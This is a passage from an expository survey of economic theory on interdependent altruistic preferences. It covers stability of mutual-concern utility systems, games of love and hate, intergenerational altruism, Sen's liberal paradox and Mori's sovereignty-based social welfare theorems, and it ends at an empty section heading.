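With a = b = 0.5, an extra plate for Romeo first raises his own utility by 1. This raises Juliet's by 0.5, which raises his by another 0.25, and so on. His total gain is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3. With a = 2 and b = 0.25, Romeo cares twice as much about Juliet's plate as about his own. His later gains are larger than in the first case, but each is still half the one before, so his total gain from an extra plate of his own is 2.

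With a = b = 2, the solution makes no sense. Both equations assume that spaghetti is good for whoever eats it, yet every plate makes both lovers worse off, so they would be happiest with no food at all. If they had to finish ten plates between them, each would want to eat all ten to spare the other. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call this solution "absurd" and quote an explanation by the economist David Pearce. If Romeo eats one plate less, his utility falls by 1, so Juliet's falls by 2, his falls by a further 4, and so on without end. The formula still gives the only pair of numbers that satisfies both equations, but no such process of adjustment leads to it.

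Limiting utility does not help. Suppose each lover eats one plate and utilities must stay between −100 and 100. The equations then have three solutions, with both lovers' utilities at −1, 100 or −100. Without limits, there may be no solution if a = b = 1, because with one plate each, each lover would have to be one unit happier than the other.

With positive weights, then, the linear model makes sense only if ab is less than 1. Romeo can give Juliet's plate more weight than his own as long as b is less than 1/a. But they cannot both give the other's plate more weight than their own, because a and b would both be above 1, and so would their product.

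This limit applies only to people who care about each other's utility. If the lovers cared directly about each other's spaghetti, Romeo could maximise c₁ + 2c₂ and Juliet c₂ + 2c₁ without any difficulty. But suppose we try to describe these same objectives, W₁ and W₂, as concern for each other's utility. We then need

W₁ = −3c₁ + 2W₂,

with a matching equation for Juliet. Juliet's utility rises by 2 when Romeo eats a plate and by only 1 when she eats it herself, so a Romeo who wanted to please her would eat it. He prefers to give her the plate only if he dislikes spaghetti.

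*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) derives weighted sums of this kind from axioms. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy a Pareto condition and are additively separable between the two people's outcomes. It also assumes midvalue consistency, which means that if one person considers two successive improvements in someone's outcome equally large, the other person does too. Both people's objectives are then weighted sums of the same two functions, v₁(x₁) and v₂(x₂), but the axioms don't determine the weights.

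These functions depend on outcomes, but Simon and colleagues think it is more faithful to the spirit of pure altruism to let each person's objective depend on the other's total value. They use the implicit function theorem to find when such objectives reduce to functions of v₁ and v₂. In the linear model, the theorem's condition fails only when ab = 1, so a = b = 2 satisfies it. Simon and colleagues do not directly require stability, because they expect a decision analyst to have little trouble eliciting well-behaved objectives from people.

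### Larger groups and changes of scale

A group can be unstable even if every pair in it is stable. Suppose three friends each put a weight of 0.6 on the utility of each of the others. The product of the weights for any two of them is 0.36, which is below 1, so each pair is stable. But if everyone consumes 1, each person's utility must satisfy U = 1 + 1.2U, so U = −5.

The general condition comes from the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, which Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses to study when interdependent utilities induce unique utility functions over allocations. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that person i puts on person j's utility, and suppose that no weight is negative. The linear system behaves well if we can find positive numbers d₁, …, dₙ such that, for every person i,

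dᵢ > the sum of aᵢⱼdⱼ over everyone else.

If each person's utility rises by their own d, the further rise each person gets from caring about the others is smaller than d, and repeated rounds of this effect shrink to zero. The equations then have exactly one solution, and extra consumption for one person never makes anybody worse off. If no such values of d exist, at least one of those two properties fails.

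For two people, the numbers exist exactly when ab < 1. If a = 2 and b = 0.25, for example, d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 1 work, because 3 > 2 and 1 > 0.75. For the three friends, the common weight must be below 0.5. This limit still allows strong concern for others, because each friend also benefits from the others' concern for one another. At a weight of 0.4, each friend values another's consumption at two thirds of her own, and the fraction approaches 1 as the weight approaches 0.5.

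Bergstrom also identifies which changes to a system leave everyone's ranking of allocations the same. One of them is to measure a person's utility on a new scale and adjust every equation in which that utility appears. Suppose a = 2 and b = 0.25, and let V₂ = 10U₂. Romeo and Juliet's equations become

U₁ = c₁ + 0.2V₂ and V₂ = 10c₂ + 2.5U₁.

Juliet now seems more devoted, with a weight of 2.5 against Romeo's 0.2, although both would make the same choices as before. We can tell from the weights who puts the other first only if we choose scales on which a plate of one's own always counts for 1. Changing the scale doesn't change the product of the weights, which is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't make an unstable pair stable.

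We can also multiply both utilities by 1 − ab. If ab < 1, this factor is positive, so it does not affect either person's ranking. Romeo's utility becomes

(1 − ab)U₁ = c₁ + ac₂.

Romeo therefore ranks allocations as he would if he cared only about how much Juliet eats. With a = b = 0.5, for instance, A, B, C and D have utilities of 13.3, 8, 8.7 and 6.7 on the original scale and 10, 6, 6.5 and 5 on the new one, so the order is the same. If he maximises expected utility, he also ranks lotteries the same way. If ab > 1, the factor is negative and the ranking reverses.

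Juliet's weight b has disappeared from the formula, so Romeo makes the same choices however much she cares about him, provided the system is stable. She cares about his total utility, which he already ranks outcomes by, so her concern cannot give him a new reason to prefer one outcome to another. An observer also can't tell from his choices whether he cares about Juliet's happiness or only about her dinner.

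With a third person, other people's feelings do influence the ranking. Suppose Romeo puts a weight of 0.5 on Juliet's utility and she puts 0.5 on her nurse's, while the nurse cares only about her own food, c₃. Romeo then maximises c₁ + 0.5c₂ + 0.25c₃, although the nurse does not appear in his own equation. If Juliet came to hate the nurse and her weight changed to −0.5, Romeo would maximise c₁ + 0.5c₂ − 0.25c₃. He would give up some of his own food to reduce the nurse's, purely for Juliet's sake. Anyone who finds this objectionable has a reason to care about something narrower than other people's total utility.

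### Equilibria of love and hate

So far, one person has chosen the whole allocation. Ray and Vohra consider games in which every player i chooses an action xᵢ and receives

uᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, everyone else's payoffs).

A player cares about other players' actions only through the payoffs those players receive. She may love some players and hate others, or feel differently about the same person depending on how well that person is doing.

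Ray and Vohra call a game coherent if two conditions hold for every combination of actions. First, the equations have exactly one solution. Second, if we insert large enough numbers for everyone's payoffs, the largest absolute value that comes out is smaller than the largest that went in. They require the same of every smaller game that we get by holding some players' payoffs fixed, and they assume that each fᵢ is continuous in the other players' payoffs. Under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal. This means that if no player can do better by changing only her own action, no other combination of actions makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

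Such a result would be false in most games, but the linear model with two players helps explain why it holds here. On suitable scales, the model satisfies the conditions whenever ab lies between −1 and 1. Let cᵢ now be the enjoyment that player i gets from her own action. Since her payoff is proportional to her own enjoyment plus a fixed multiple of the other player's, she chooses the action that maximizes cᵢ. Any other pair of actions lowers c₁ by some amount p and c₂ by some amount q, where neither p nor q is negative. A player who loves her opponent cannot gain from this change.

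Now suppose they hate each other, with a = −h and b = −k. For neither to lose, we need p ≤ hq and q ≤ kp, so p ≤ hkp. Since hk is less than 1, this holds only if p and q are both zero.

The general proof begins with a lemma that a change of action benefits a player if and only if it would benefit her with everyone else's payoff held fixed. Feedback can therefore change the size of her gain but not its sign. For two players, Ray and Vohra show that if some other pair of actions were better for both, the equations for that pair would have a second solution, which coherence rules out. They extend the argument to more players by removing players while holding their payoffs fixed. They also prove that an equilibrium without randomised strategies exists if the set of actions is compact, the payoff functions are continuous in actions as well as payoffs, and the bound on payoffs is uniform.

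Coherence is essential to the theorem. Ray and Vohra describe an example of Bergstrom's about Hatfield and McCoy, who each enjoy up to one unit of whiskey but hate each other with a weight of −2. Solving their equations gives

u₁ = −x₁/3 + 2x₂/3,

and the same with the names swapped. Neither drinks anything in equilibrium, so both payoffs are 0. If both drank a full unit, each would have 1/3. As with a = b = 2, the equations have a unique solution but feedback grows without limit.

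The theorem also implies that no game of this kind can reproduce the prisoner's dilemma, whose only equilibrium is worse for both players than cooperation. Suppose two players receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector receives 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. We can try to reproduce these payoffs by making each player's payoff depend on the opponent's. A cooperator receives 3 if the opponent's payoff is at most 3, falling steadily to 0 as the opponent's payoff rises to 4. A defector receives 4 if the opponent's payoff is at most 0 and 1 if it is at least 1, with a steady decline in between. The original payoffs satisfy these rules in all four outcomes. But when one player defects and the other cooperates, the rules also allow the defector to receive 1 and the cooperator 3, so the players' actions no longer determine their payoffs.

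Ray and Vohra do not suggest that such games are common. The restriction that players affect each other only through payoffs excludes much of what altruists do. If Romeo gives Juliet a plate of spaghetti, he directly changes what she eats, so her payoff depends on his action as well as his payoff. Ray and Vohra also point out that equilibria are generally inefficient when people with interdependent payoffs trade in a market, because benevolent traders may want to give others more than the market allows. In the games the theorem covers, every coherent set of weights leads to efficient equilibria, so we can't use efficiency to choose among them.

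### Altruism towards every later generation

Parents care about their children, who will care about their own children, and so on. If earlier generations' consumption does not affect later ones' preferences, this concern runs in only one direction, so there is no circle. But the chain has no last generation, so we cannot find the utilities by working backwards from the end. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) gives axioms for generation 0's preferences over infinite consumption streams (c₀, c₁, c₂, …). It assumes that generation 0 uses its own preferences to judge how well off each later generation would be, perhaps because it cannot know what people born much later will want.

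Four of their eight axioms are mainly technical. They require that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that generation 0 cares about both its own consumption and the future, and that for every possible future, some constant level of consumption is at least as good and another is no better. The other four concern altruism. Suppose generation 0 is a grandmother comparing two consumption streams.

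- Pure altruism requires her to be indifferent if she consumes the same in both streams and every later generation is equally well off in both.
- Intergenerational separability lets her ignore any generation that is equally well off in both streams, and lets her ignore her own consumption if it is the same in both.
- Monotonicity requires her to prefer the stream in which her son is better off, if her own consumption and everyone else's well-being are the same. It also prevents the infinitely distant future from overturning a ranking that holds at every finite horizon.
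- Altruism stationarity applies when she consumes the same in both streams and her son is equally well off in both. If we remove him from the family line, so that all later generations move one step closer to her, her ranking must not change.

The technical axioms and pure altruism already imply that her utility depends only on her own consumption and on later generations' utilities. With all eight axioms, it takes the form

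U₀ = u(c₀) + αG(U₁) + α²G(U₂) + α³G(U₃) + …,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and G is a bounded, increasing function. Conversely, all preferences of this form satisfy the axioms. Galperti and Strulovici could not simply apply Debreu's theorem on additive utility, because nobody can change the son's utility and his daughter's independently if he cares about her. They show that small changes can still be independent, apply the theorem to each small region and join the results together.

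The grandmother's preferences determine α exactly and u up to a positive affine transformation. Choosing a scale for u then determines G. But two grandmothers can satisfy all the axioms and still have different α, u and G, so the theorem identifies a unique family of objectives.

The formula also limits how much her descendants' utility can affect hers. The difference in G between any two utility levels must be less than (1 − α)/α times the difference between those levels. The discount factors α, α², α³, … add up to α/(1 − α), so if every later generation's utility rose by one unit, hers would rise by less than one. This is the dominant-diagonal condition again, applied to an infinite chain in which every d is equal.

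If G is a straight line with slope g, the formula simplifies to

U₀ = u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + δ³u(c₃) + …],

where δ = α(1 + g) and β = g/(1 + g). Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. For example, α = 0.5 and g = 0.6 give δ = 0.8 and β = 0.375. The grandmother then puts a weight of 0.3 on her son's consumption utility, 0.24 on her granddaughter's and 0.192 on the next generation's. The figure of 0.24 has two parts: 0.15 because she cares about her granddaughter directly, and 0.09 because her son does.

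Generations will disagree even if they all have the same preferences. Suppose the son can give up one unit of consumption utility so that his daughter gains two. To him, this is a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.6, so he refuses. To his mother, it is a loss of 0.3 and a gain of 0.48, so she wants him to agree, even though she would refuse in his position. In Galperti and Strulovici's theory, this inconsistency follows from caring directly about more than one later generation, though people usually attribute it to impatience or weakness of will.

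In Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 model, the grandmother cares about later generations only through her son, so she ranks everything after her own lifetime exactly as he does, which avoids the disagreement. One version is exponential discounting, with weights 1, δ, δ² and so on, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak considered perfect altruism in 1968. Galperti and Strulovici take the opposite view, because under exponential discounting the grandmother has no direct concern for her granddaughter. A planner can still get exponential weights from quasi-hyperbolic preferences by adding up every generation's total utility with weights 1, α, α² and so on. In the example, the planner's weight on the son's consumption utility is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

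The weight on one generation's consumption is independent of what other generations consume only if G is a straight line. Suppose instead that G flattens as utility rises. If the son becomes much richer, his total utility rises, and the slope of G might fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The grandmother's weight on his consumption utility then falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Her weight on her granddaughter's also falls, from 0.24 to 0.18, because the son's pleasure in his daughter's consumption now matters less to the grandmother. Galperti and Strulovici exclude such effects with a further axiom, consumption independence. It requires that the grandmother's trade-off between her own consumption and her son's not depend on what his descendants consume, and that her trade-off between her own consumption and his descendants' not depend on what he consumes.

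Under all these formulas, generation 0 puts itself ahead of any single later generation. If it could swap consumption utilities with one of them, it would always keep the higher level for itself. The later generations can still outweigh it together, and in the example their weights add up to 1.5.

Altruism stationarity is the most questionable of these axioms. It makes direct concern shrink by the same factor at every step, but a grandmother might care about the children and grandchildren she knows and have no direct concern for anyone born after her death. The assumption that she judges her descendants' lives by her own preferences also fits poorly with pure altruism, because if their tastes differ from hers, she is promoting a utility that none of them has.

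### When one parent is more altruistic than another

*On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) allows for a child whose tastes differ from the parent's. It also uses rankings instead of utility numbers. If a parent adds her child's utility to her own, rescaling the child's utility can change what she chooses, as with the sums of welfare earlier.

Dziewulski and Woźny describe a parent by a rule A that assigns her a ranking for each ranking the child might have. One parent is more altruistic than another if, for every ranking the child might have and every menu, the child likes the first parent's choice at least as much as the second's. (If a parent has several equally good choices, the definition compares the sets of choices.) They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on pairs of options. Whenever the child strictly prefers x to y, the first parent must find x at least as good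 as y if the second does, and must strictly prefer x if the second does.

This definition is demanding because it must hold whatever the child's ranking. Suppose one parent always maximises c₁ + c₂ and another always maximises c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ is the parent's consumption and c₂ the child's. The first chooses C from the earlier menu and the second chooses D. A selfish child prefers the second parent, but a child who mainly wants the parent to eat prefers the first, so neither parent is more altruistic than the other. Dziewulski and Woźny call parents egocentric, or paternalistic, if their ranking never responds to the child's. They prove that two different egocentric parents are never comparable if the set of possible rankings is varied enough. A conformist, who adopts the child's ranking, is more altruistic than any other parent.

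Their framework covers only one-way influence, which avoids the problem of Romeo and Juliet. If two conformists had to decide something together, any shared ranking would satisfy both their rules, so the rules would not determine which ranking they share.

To say whether a parent is altruistic, and not just more altruistic than someone else, we need to know what she would want for herself. Dziewulski and Woźny define a core preference as a ranking that the parent follows whenever the child is indifferent. They call her altruistic if she is more altruistic than an egocentric parent with the same core preference. They prove that this holds if and only if she satisfies a Pareto condition: if x is at least as good as y both for the child and under her core preference, then she finds x at least as good as y, and she strictly prefers x if it is strictly better under her core preference.

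This condition leaves her a lot of freedom. With finitely many options and no restriction on rankings, she can follow her core preference in every conflict with the child. She can also adopt the others-first ranking, which always sides with the child and uses her core preference only to break ties, or many of the rules in between. So even if we know her core preference, we don't know how she will settle a conflict.

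Nor do her choices always reveal a single core preference. Suppose there are three options and the child might have any of three rankings:

| Possible ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | y | z |
| Second | y | z | x |
| Third | y and z tied | – | x |

If the parent always follows the first ranking, it is one of her core preferences. But the second ranking also meets the definition. The child could be indifferent only between y and z, and both rankings place y above z. The rankings disagree about x, but the child always has a stake in choices involving x, so we never observe what the parent would choose if the child had none.

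Dziewulski and Woźny solve this problem by requiring a rich enough set of possible rankings. If one possible child finds x at least as good as y, and another finds y at least as good as x, some possible child must be indifferent between the two options. The parent then has at most one core preference. If she had two, they would disagree about some pair of options. Under the condition, some possible child is indifferent between those options, and the parent cannot follow both core preferences when choosing for that child.

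The set of possible rankings is rich enough if it contains every ranking of bundles of goods in which more is always better, because any two bundles that children with such rankings could order in opposite ways are also equally good for some child. The set need not include a child who is indifferent to everything. However, this richness condition does not guarantee that a core preference exists. If two children are each indifferent between x and y, and a parent strictly prefers x for one and y for the other, she has no core preference.

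## Respecting each person's say over their own life

A pure altruist wants other people to have whatever they themselves prefer. But much real concern for others is paternalistic, meaning it depends on what other people have or do, judged by the altruist's standards rather than theirs. When people hold paternalistic views about each other, an objective that takes everyone's preferences into account may require overruling someone's choices about their own life.

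### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen drew attention to this conflict in 1970 with an example about the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. As Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, describes it, one person is a prude who would rather read the book herself than let somebody else read it. The other person would like to read it, but would enjoy forcing the prude to read it even more. If we call the prude Ann and the other person Bob, they have these preferences:

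| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nobody reads it | Ann reads it | Bob reads it |
| Bob | Ann reads it | Bob reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen's liberal condition lets each person decide how society ranks at least one pair of options. If Bob isn't reading the book, Ann should decide whether to read it. She would rather not, so society should prefer "nobody" to "Ann". If Ann isn't reading it, Bob should decide whether to read it. He would like to, so society should prefer "Bob" to "nobody". But Ann and Bob both prefer "Ann" to "Bob", so under weak Pareto society must too. Society's preferences then form a cycle. Sen proved that no social ranking can satisfy both the liberal condition and weak Pareto for every possible set of individual preferences.

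Most attempts to avoid the paradox restrict people's preferences or weaken one of the two conditions. In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) instead strengthens the liberal condition, drops the Pareto condition, and works out which objectives remain.

### Separating one's own outcome from everyone else's

In Mori's model, each person i has a set Xᵢ of individual outcomes, such as the meals she might eat or the schools she might attend. A social outcome specifies one individual outcome for each person. The set of social outcomes is the product X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ, which contains every combination. In Sen's example, each of the two people either reads the book or doesn't, so there are four social outcomes, including one in which they both read it. Each person and society have preferences over lotteries on the whole set, and these preferences obey expected utility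 theory.

Mori makes one further assumption about individuals, mutual independence. Suppose two lotteries give Ann the same chances of each outcome for herself, and also give the same chances of each combination of outcomes for everyone else. The lotteries can then differ only in how Ann's outcome is correlated with other people's. Mutual independence requires Ann to be indifferent between them. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that this holds if and only if person i's utility is a sum of two parts:

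uᵢ(x) = sᵢ(xᵢ) + oᵢ(everyone else's outcomes).

Mori interprets sᵢ as person i's self-regarding utility and oᵢ as her other-regarding utility. For example, Ann might lose 1 unit of utility if she reads the book and 2 if Bob reads it, while Bob gains 1 if he reads it and 2 if Ann does. These numbers reproduce both rows of the table.

The other-regarding part can take almost any form. Ann may be kind or spiteful, she may disagree with Bob about what is good for him, and she may want Bob and Carol to end up equal to each other. But she cannot care how her position compares with theirs. In Myerson's coin-toss example, Ann and Bob have the same chances whether they end up equal or unequal, so mutual independence requires Ann to be indifferent between the two. An agent with Fehr and Schmidt's aversion to inequality prefers to end up equal, so Mori's theorems do not apply to her. Mori also mentions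 pupils whose opinion of a school depends on who their classmates would be.

### Why sovereignty leads to a weighted sum

If two lotteries give the same chances of each combination of outcomes for everyone except Ann, only Ann's outcome is at stake in the choice between them. Individual sovereignty then requires society to adopt Ann's preference. The same applies to every other person.

This axiom is demanding because it covers risks as well as sure outcomes. A car passenger and the government may agree that a serious injury is worse than a little discomfort. But if the passenger would accept the small risk of travelling without a seat belt, the government violates sovereignty by forbidding it.

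Mori's first theorem says that, if everyone satisfies mutual independence, society satisfies sovereignty if and only if it maximises the expected value of

u₀ = a₁s₁(x₁) + a₂s₂(x₂) + … + aₙsₙ(xₙ),

where every weight aᵢ is positive. The other-regarding utilities have disappeared.

The proof has three steps.

- **Society must satisfy mutual independence too.** If two lotteries differ only in how Ann's outcome is correlated with other people's, Ann is indifferent. Only her outcome is at stake, in the sense just defined, so society must be indifferent as well. By Fishburn's theorem, society's utility is the sum of a function of Ann's outcome and a function of everyone else's. The same is true for Bob and for each other person.
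- **Society's utility is a sum over people.** We can get from any social outcome to any other by changing one person's outcome at a time. By the first step, the effect of each change on society's utility depends only on the person whose outcome changes, so the total effect is a sum of separate effects.
- **Each term is a rescaled self-regarding utility.** If we hold everyone else's outcome fixed, society must rank lotteries over Ann's outcomes exactly as she does. By the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, society's function for Ann is therefore a positive multiple of s₁ plus a constant.

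Sovereignty directly covers only choices that affect a single person's outcome. It constrains all other choices because society obeys expected utility theory, which is also why utilities are added in Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi's observer, however, adds up people's full utilities, including their concern for others.

In Sen's example, society's utility falls by a₁ if Ann reads the book and rises by a₂ if Bob does. Whatever the weights, the best outcome is that only Bob reads it and the worst is that only Ann does. Society's ranking has no cycle, but it puts these two outcomes in the opposite order to both Ann's and Bob's rankings. Mori's opening example is a wealthy person who supports higher taxes on the rich out of concern for fairness. If sovereignty holds, society counts this person's lost consumption against the policy and ignores their approval of it, except perhaps when setting the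 weights.

### Where the axiom loses its force

The second step of the proof needs a set of outcomes in which one person's outcome can change while everyone else's stays the same. This is often impossible. Suppose three people must share three houses, a, b and c, with one house each. Person 1 has utility 2 if she gets a, 1 if she gets b and 0 if she gets c. She might like living in a best, or she might prefer to live in c but care even more about keeping the others out of a, which she can only do by taking it herself. Self-regarding utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c fit her preferences just as well, if we add other-regarding utilities of 2, 0 and −2.

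No two allocations of the three houses differ in only one person's outcome, so sovereignty never applies, and society may rank the allocations in any way consistent with expected utility. Adding a fourth house restores the theorem, because people can then move one at a time into whichever house is empty. Mori proves that the theorem holds whenever any feasible outcome can be reached from any other through a series of feasible changes, each affecting only one person's outcome. This condition fails when exactly 100 units of food must be divided among several people, since nobody can have more unless somebody else has less, but it holds if they may leave some of the food uneaten.

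Sovereignty also needs adjusting if people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob each hope for a prize, and the prizes they win depend on which of three states occurs:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bob's probabilities | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Winners under act f | Both | Ann | Neither |
| Winners under act g | Neither | Bob | Both |

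Ann thinks that Bob has a one-half chance of a prize under either act, while her own chance is 3/4 under f and 1/4 under g. She concludes that only her outcome is at stake and prefers f. By the same reasoning, Bob concludes that only his outcome is at stake and prefers g. Society cannot defer to both, so Mori restricts sovereignty as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restricted the Pareto condition, to acts whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If at least one person cares about their own outcome, Mori's result resembles theirs, except that society adds up self-regarding utilities.

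### Setting the weights by a geometric mean

Mori's first theorem, like Harsanyi's, identifies a unique family of objectives. To choose one member of the family, Mori uses the comparisons that people already make between others. Someone who gives money to one charity and not another has made such a comparison, and so has a voter who supports a policy that helps some people and harms others.

The second theorem needs a much stronger assumption about individuals. Everyone must value each person's outcomes as that person does, including under risk, and must put some positive weight on them. Person i's utility is then

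uᵢ = αᵢ₁s₁(x₁) + αᵢ₂s₂(x₂) + … + αᵢₙsₙ(xₙ),

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that i puts on person j. People may still disagree about how much each person matters. The assumption excludes Sen's prude, anyone who hates somebody else, and anyone who is completely selfish, although the weights on other people can be tiny. Mori concedes that it is strong. One defence is that people who accept sovereignty for society might also respect it in their own decisions about others.

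As in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights have no meaning by themselves. But people's choices do reveal how they trade one person's improvement against another's. Suppose Ann could have a shorter commute, Bob a quieter flat and Carol a garden. If someone is indifferent between a quieter flat for Bob and a one-half chance of a shorter commute for Ann, Ann's improvement is worth twice as much as Bob's to that person, which gives a ratio of 2. We now need a rule that turns everyone's ratios into a ratio for society. Mori imposes three axioms on this rule:

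- Unanimity requires society to adopt any preferences that everyone shares.
- Anonymity requires society's preferences to stay the same if people exchange preferences while keeping their own outcomes. Ann's opinion of how much her commute matters therefore counts no more than Bob's or Carol's opinion of it.
- Independence of outside concerns applies when only some people's outcomes are at stake. Society's preference must then depend only on how individuals rank those people's outcomes. If Carol changes her mind about gardens, or Ann starts to care more about Carol, society's trade-off between Ann and Bob must not change.

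With at least three people, these axioms hold if and only if society's ratio between any two people is the geometric mean of everyone's ratios. If r₁, …, rₙ are the individual ratios, society's ratio is

(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n).

For example, if three people hold ratios of 2, 1/2 and 8 between Ann and Bob, the product is 8 and its cube root is 2, so society values Ann's improvement twice as much as Bob's.

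The axioms already imply sovereignty, since everyone agrees about how to rank Ann's own outcomes when only hers are at stake. By the first theorem, society therefore maximises a weighted sum. By independence of outside concerns, its ratio between Ann and Bob depends only on individuals' ratios between the two. The third person then becomes important. For every individual, the ratio of Ann to Bob multiplied by the ratio of Bob to Carol equals the ratio of Ann to Carol, and the same must be true for society. Most kinds of average fail this test:

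| | Ann to Bob | Bob to Carol | Ann to Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's ratio | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Bob's ratio | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Carol's ratio | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.5 | 3.04 | 5.83 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The geometric means are consistent, but the first two arithmetic means multiply to 10.6, not 5.83, and the first two medians multiply to 2, not 1.

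To see that only the geometric mean works, write φ for the function that turns a list of individual ratios into society's ratio. Unanimity and the multiplication rule imply that φ is the same for every pair of people and that φ(r)φ(t) = φ(rt), where r and t are lists of ratios and rt multiplies them person by person. We can therefore split φ into one factor for each individual. By anonymity, these factors come from a single function g, so

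φ(r) = g(r₁)g(r₂)…g(rₙ).

If everyone's ratio is c, unanimity requires society's ratio to be c too, so g(c)ⁿ = c and g(c) is the nth root of c. With only two people, there is no third comparison to check, and other averages also satisfy the axioms.

Given people's preferences, the axioms leave exactly one social ranking, so the objective is unique. The rule doesn't depend on how we scale anyone's utility, and unlike relative utilitarianism, it doesn't use anyone's best or worst outcome. Relative utilitarianism violates independence of outside concerns, because rescaling a person's whole utility to run from 0 to 1 makes her influence on the trade-off between Ann and Bob depend on how much she cares about Carol.

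The geometric mean rewards selfishness and penalises self-sacrifice. In a group of three, if Ann becomes eight times as partial to herself relative to each of the others, society's weight on her doubles relative to theirs. If she becomes one-eighth as partial to herself, her weight halves. One person's attitude makes almost no difference in a large population, but a widely shared prejudice has its full effect. If everyone halves the weight they put on members of a minority, society does too. Mori regards this as a serious concern and points out that relative utilitarianism also lets people's prejudices influence society. Mori adds that if we treat the rule as a description of how legislatures weigh interests, the problem is a reason to have courts and constitutions that respond less directly to people's preferences.

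### Policies that everyone prefers and society rejects

In Sen's example, the conflict with the Pareto condition came from preferences about what other people read. Mori's second theorem excludes such preferences, but the geometric mean can still conflict with Pareto. Mori gives an example with these weights:

| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Bob | Weight on Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
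| Bob | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Carol | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose a policy lowers Ann's self-regarding utility by 17 and raises Bob's and Carol's by 16 each. Ann's total utility rises by 15, because she cares about all three people equally. Bob's and Carol's each rise by 1, since −17 + 16 + 2 = 1. All three prefer the policy, including Ann, the only one whose self-regarding utility falls. But society's utility falls by 1, since −17 + 8 + 8 = −1. The rule therefore violates weak Pareto as well as strong Pareto.

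This happens because society sets each ratio of weights separately. Carol's low weight on Bob halves his weight relative to Ann's, and Bob's low weight on Carol halves hers. Society therefore puts a low weight on both Bob and Carol, although no individual does.

This failure comes from independence of outside concerns, not from sovereignty. An observer who added up the three people's full utilities would approve the policy, with a gain of 17, and would still satisfy sovereignty, because everyone in the example values each person's outcomes as that person does. But no rule for three people can satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity and independence of outside concerns together. Strong Pareto implies unanimity, so the rule would have to be the geometric mean, which violates strong Pareto. Any rule that satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity must therefore make society's trade-off between Ann and Bob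 depend on how people feel about Carol.

Independence of outside concerns seems harder to defend than sovereignty. Ignoring Ann's feelings about Carol is reasonable when only Ann and Bob are affected, but less reasonable if it leads society to reject a policy that all three want.

### Keeping Pareto instead

Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto condition and reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Mori's first theorem. They show that a social ranking that satisfies Pareto must closely match people's ethical views. For example, people's aversion to income inequality among strangers tightly limits how much inequality society may accept. Similarly, if people are paternalistic about each other's choices, society must be paternalistic too. In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding utility, which depends on their own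 consumption, and an other-regarding utility, which depends on everyone's. If the social objective increases with each person's utility, the other-regarding parts determine it almost entirely.

Other-regarding utilities can dominate when society adds up everyone's utilities. Suppose Bob gains 1 unit of utility from reading a book, and each of a million strangers loses 0.001 because they disapprove. The strangers' total loss of 1,000 outweighs Bob's gain. Bob's self-regarding utility counts only once, but the total loss from objections grows with the population, so in a large society even faint concern can decide whether he should read the book.

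Both results allow people to care about what others consume and let individual utility be a sum of self-regarding and other-regarding parts. They differ because Mori assumes sovereignty, while Eden and Piacquadio assume Pareto. Under sovereignty, Bob's preference alone decides whether he reads the book. The Pareto condition requires the social objective to increase with every person's total utility, and each stranger's total includes disapproval of Bob's reading it. The condition doesn't settle the choice directly, though, because Bob and the strangers disagree.

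Neither axiom is acceptable in every case. Sovereignty lets Bob read without interference, but it also requires society to ignore a unanimous wish to help somebody in a way that person would not choose. Under Pareto, everyone's considered views about society count, but so do busybodies' preferences about other people's private lives. Sen's example is more damaging to Pareto. Ann and Bob agree that she should read the book only because each wants to interfere with the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that the outcome is good for either of them.

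John Stuart Mill's liberalism suggests another criterion, which Green formalises by distinguishing a person's preferences from her interests. A group may make a change if every member supports it or is indifferent, and it doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside the group. Bob may read the book because Ann's disapproval does not count as damage to her interests. Every Pareto improvement meets Mill's criterion, since the group can include everyone.

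Green proves that, under certain conditions, the two criteria approve exactly the same changes. One condition is a form of non-paternalism, under which a person accepts a change if it doesn't harm her own interests and everyone else accepts it. Another is that people's interests can vary independently.

Without independent interests, the criteria can differ even if people satisfy this form of non-paternalism. Green describes four people who must choose a point on a line. Two would be better off further to the left but prefer to move right, and the reverse is true of the other two. For a move in either direction, one pair prefers it and the other pair benefits from it, so Mill's criterion allows every move. But the pairs always disagree, so no move is a Pareto improvement.

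### The double-counting argument

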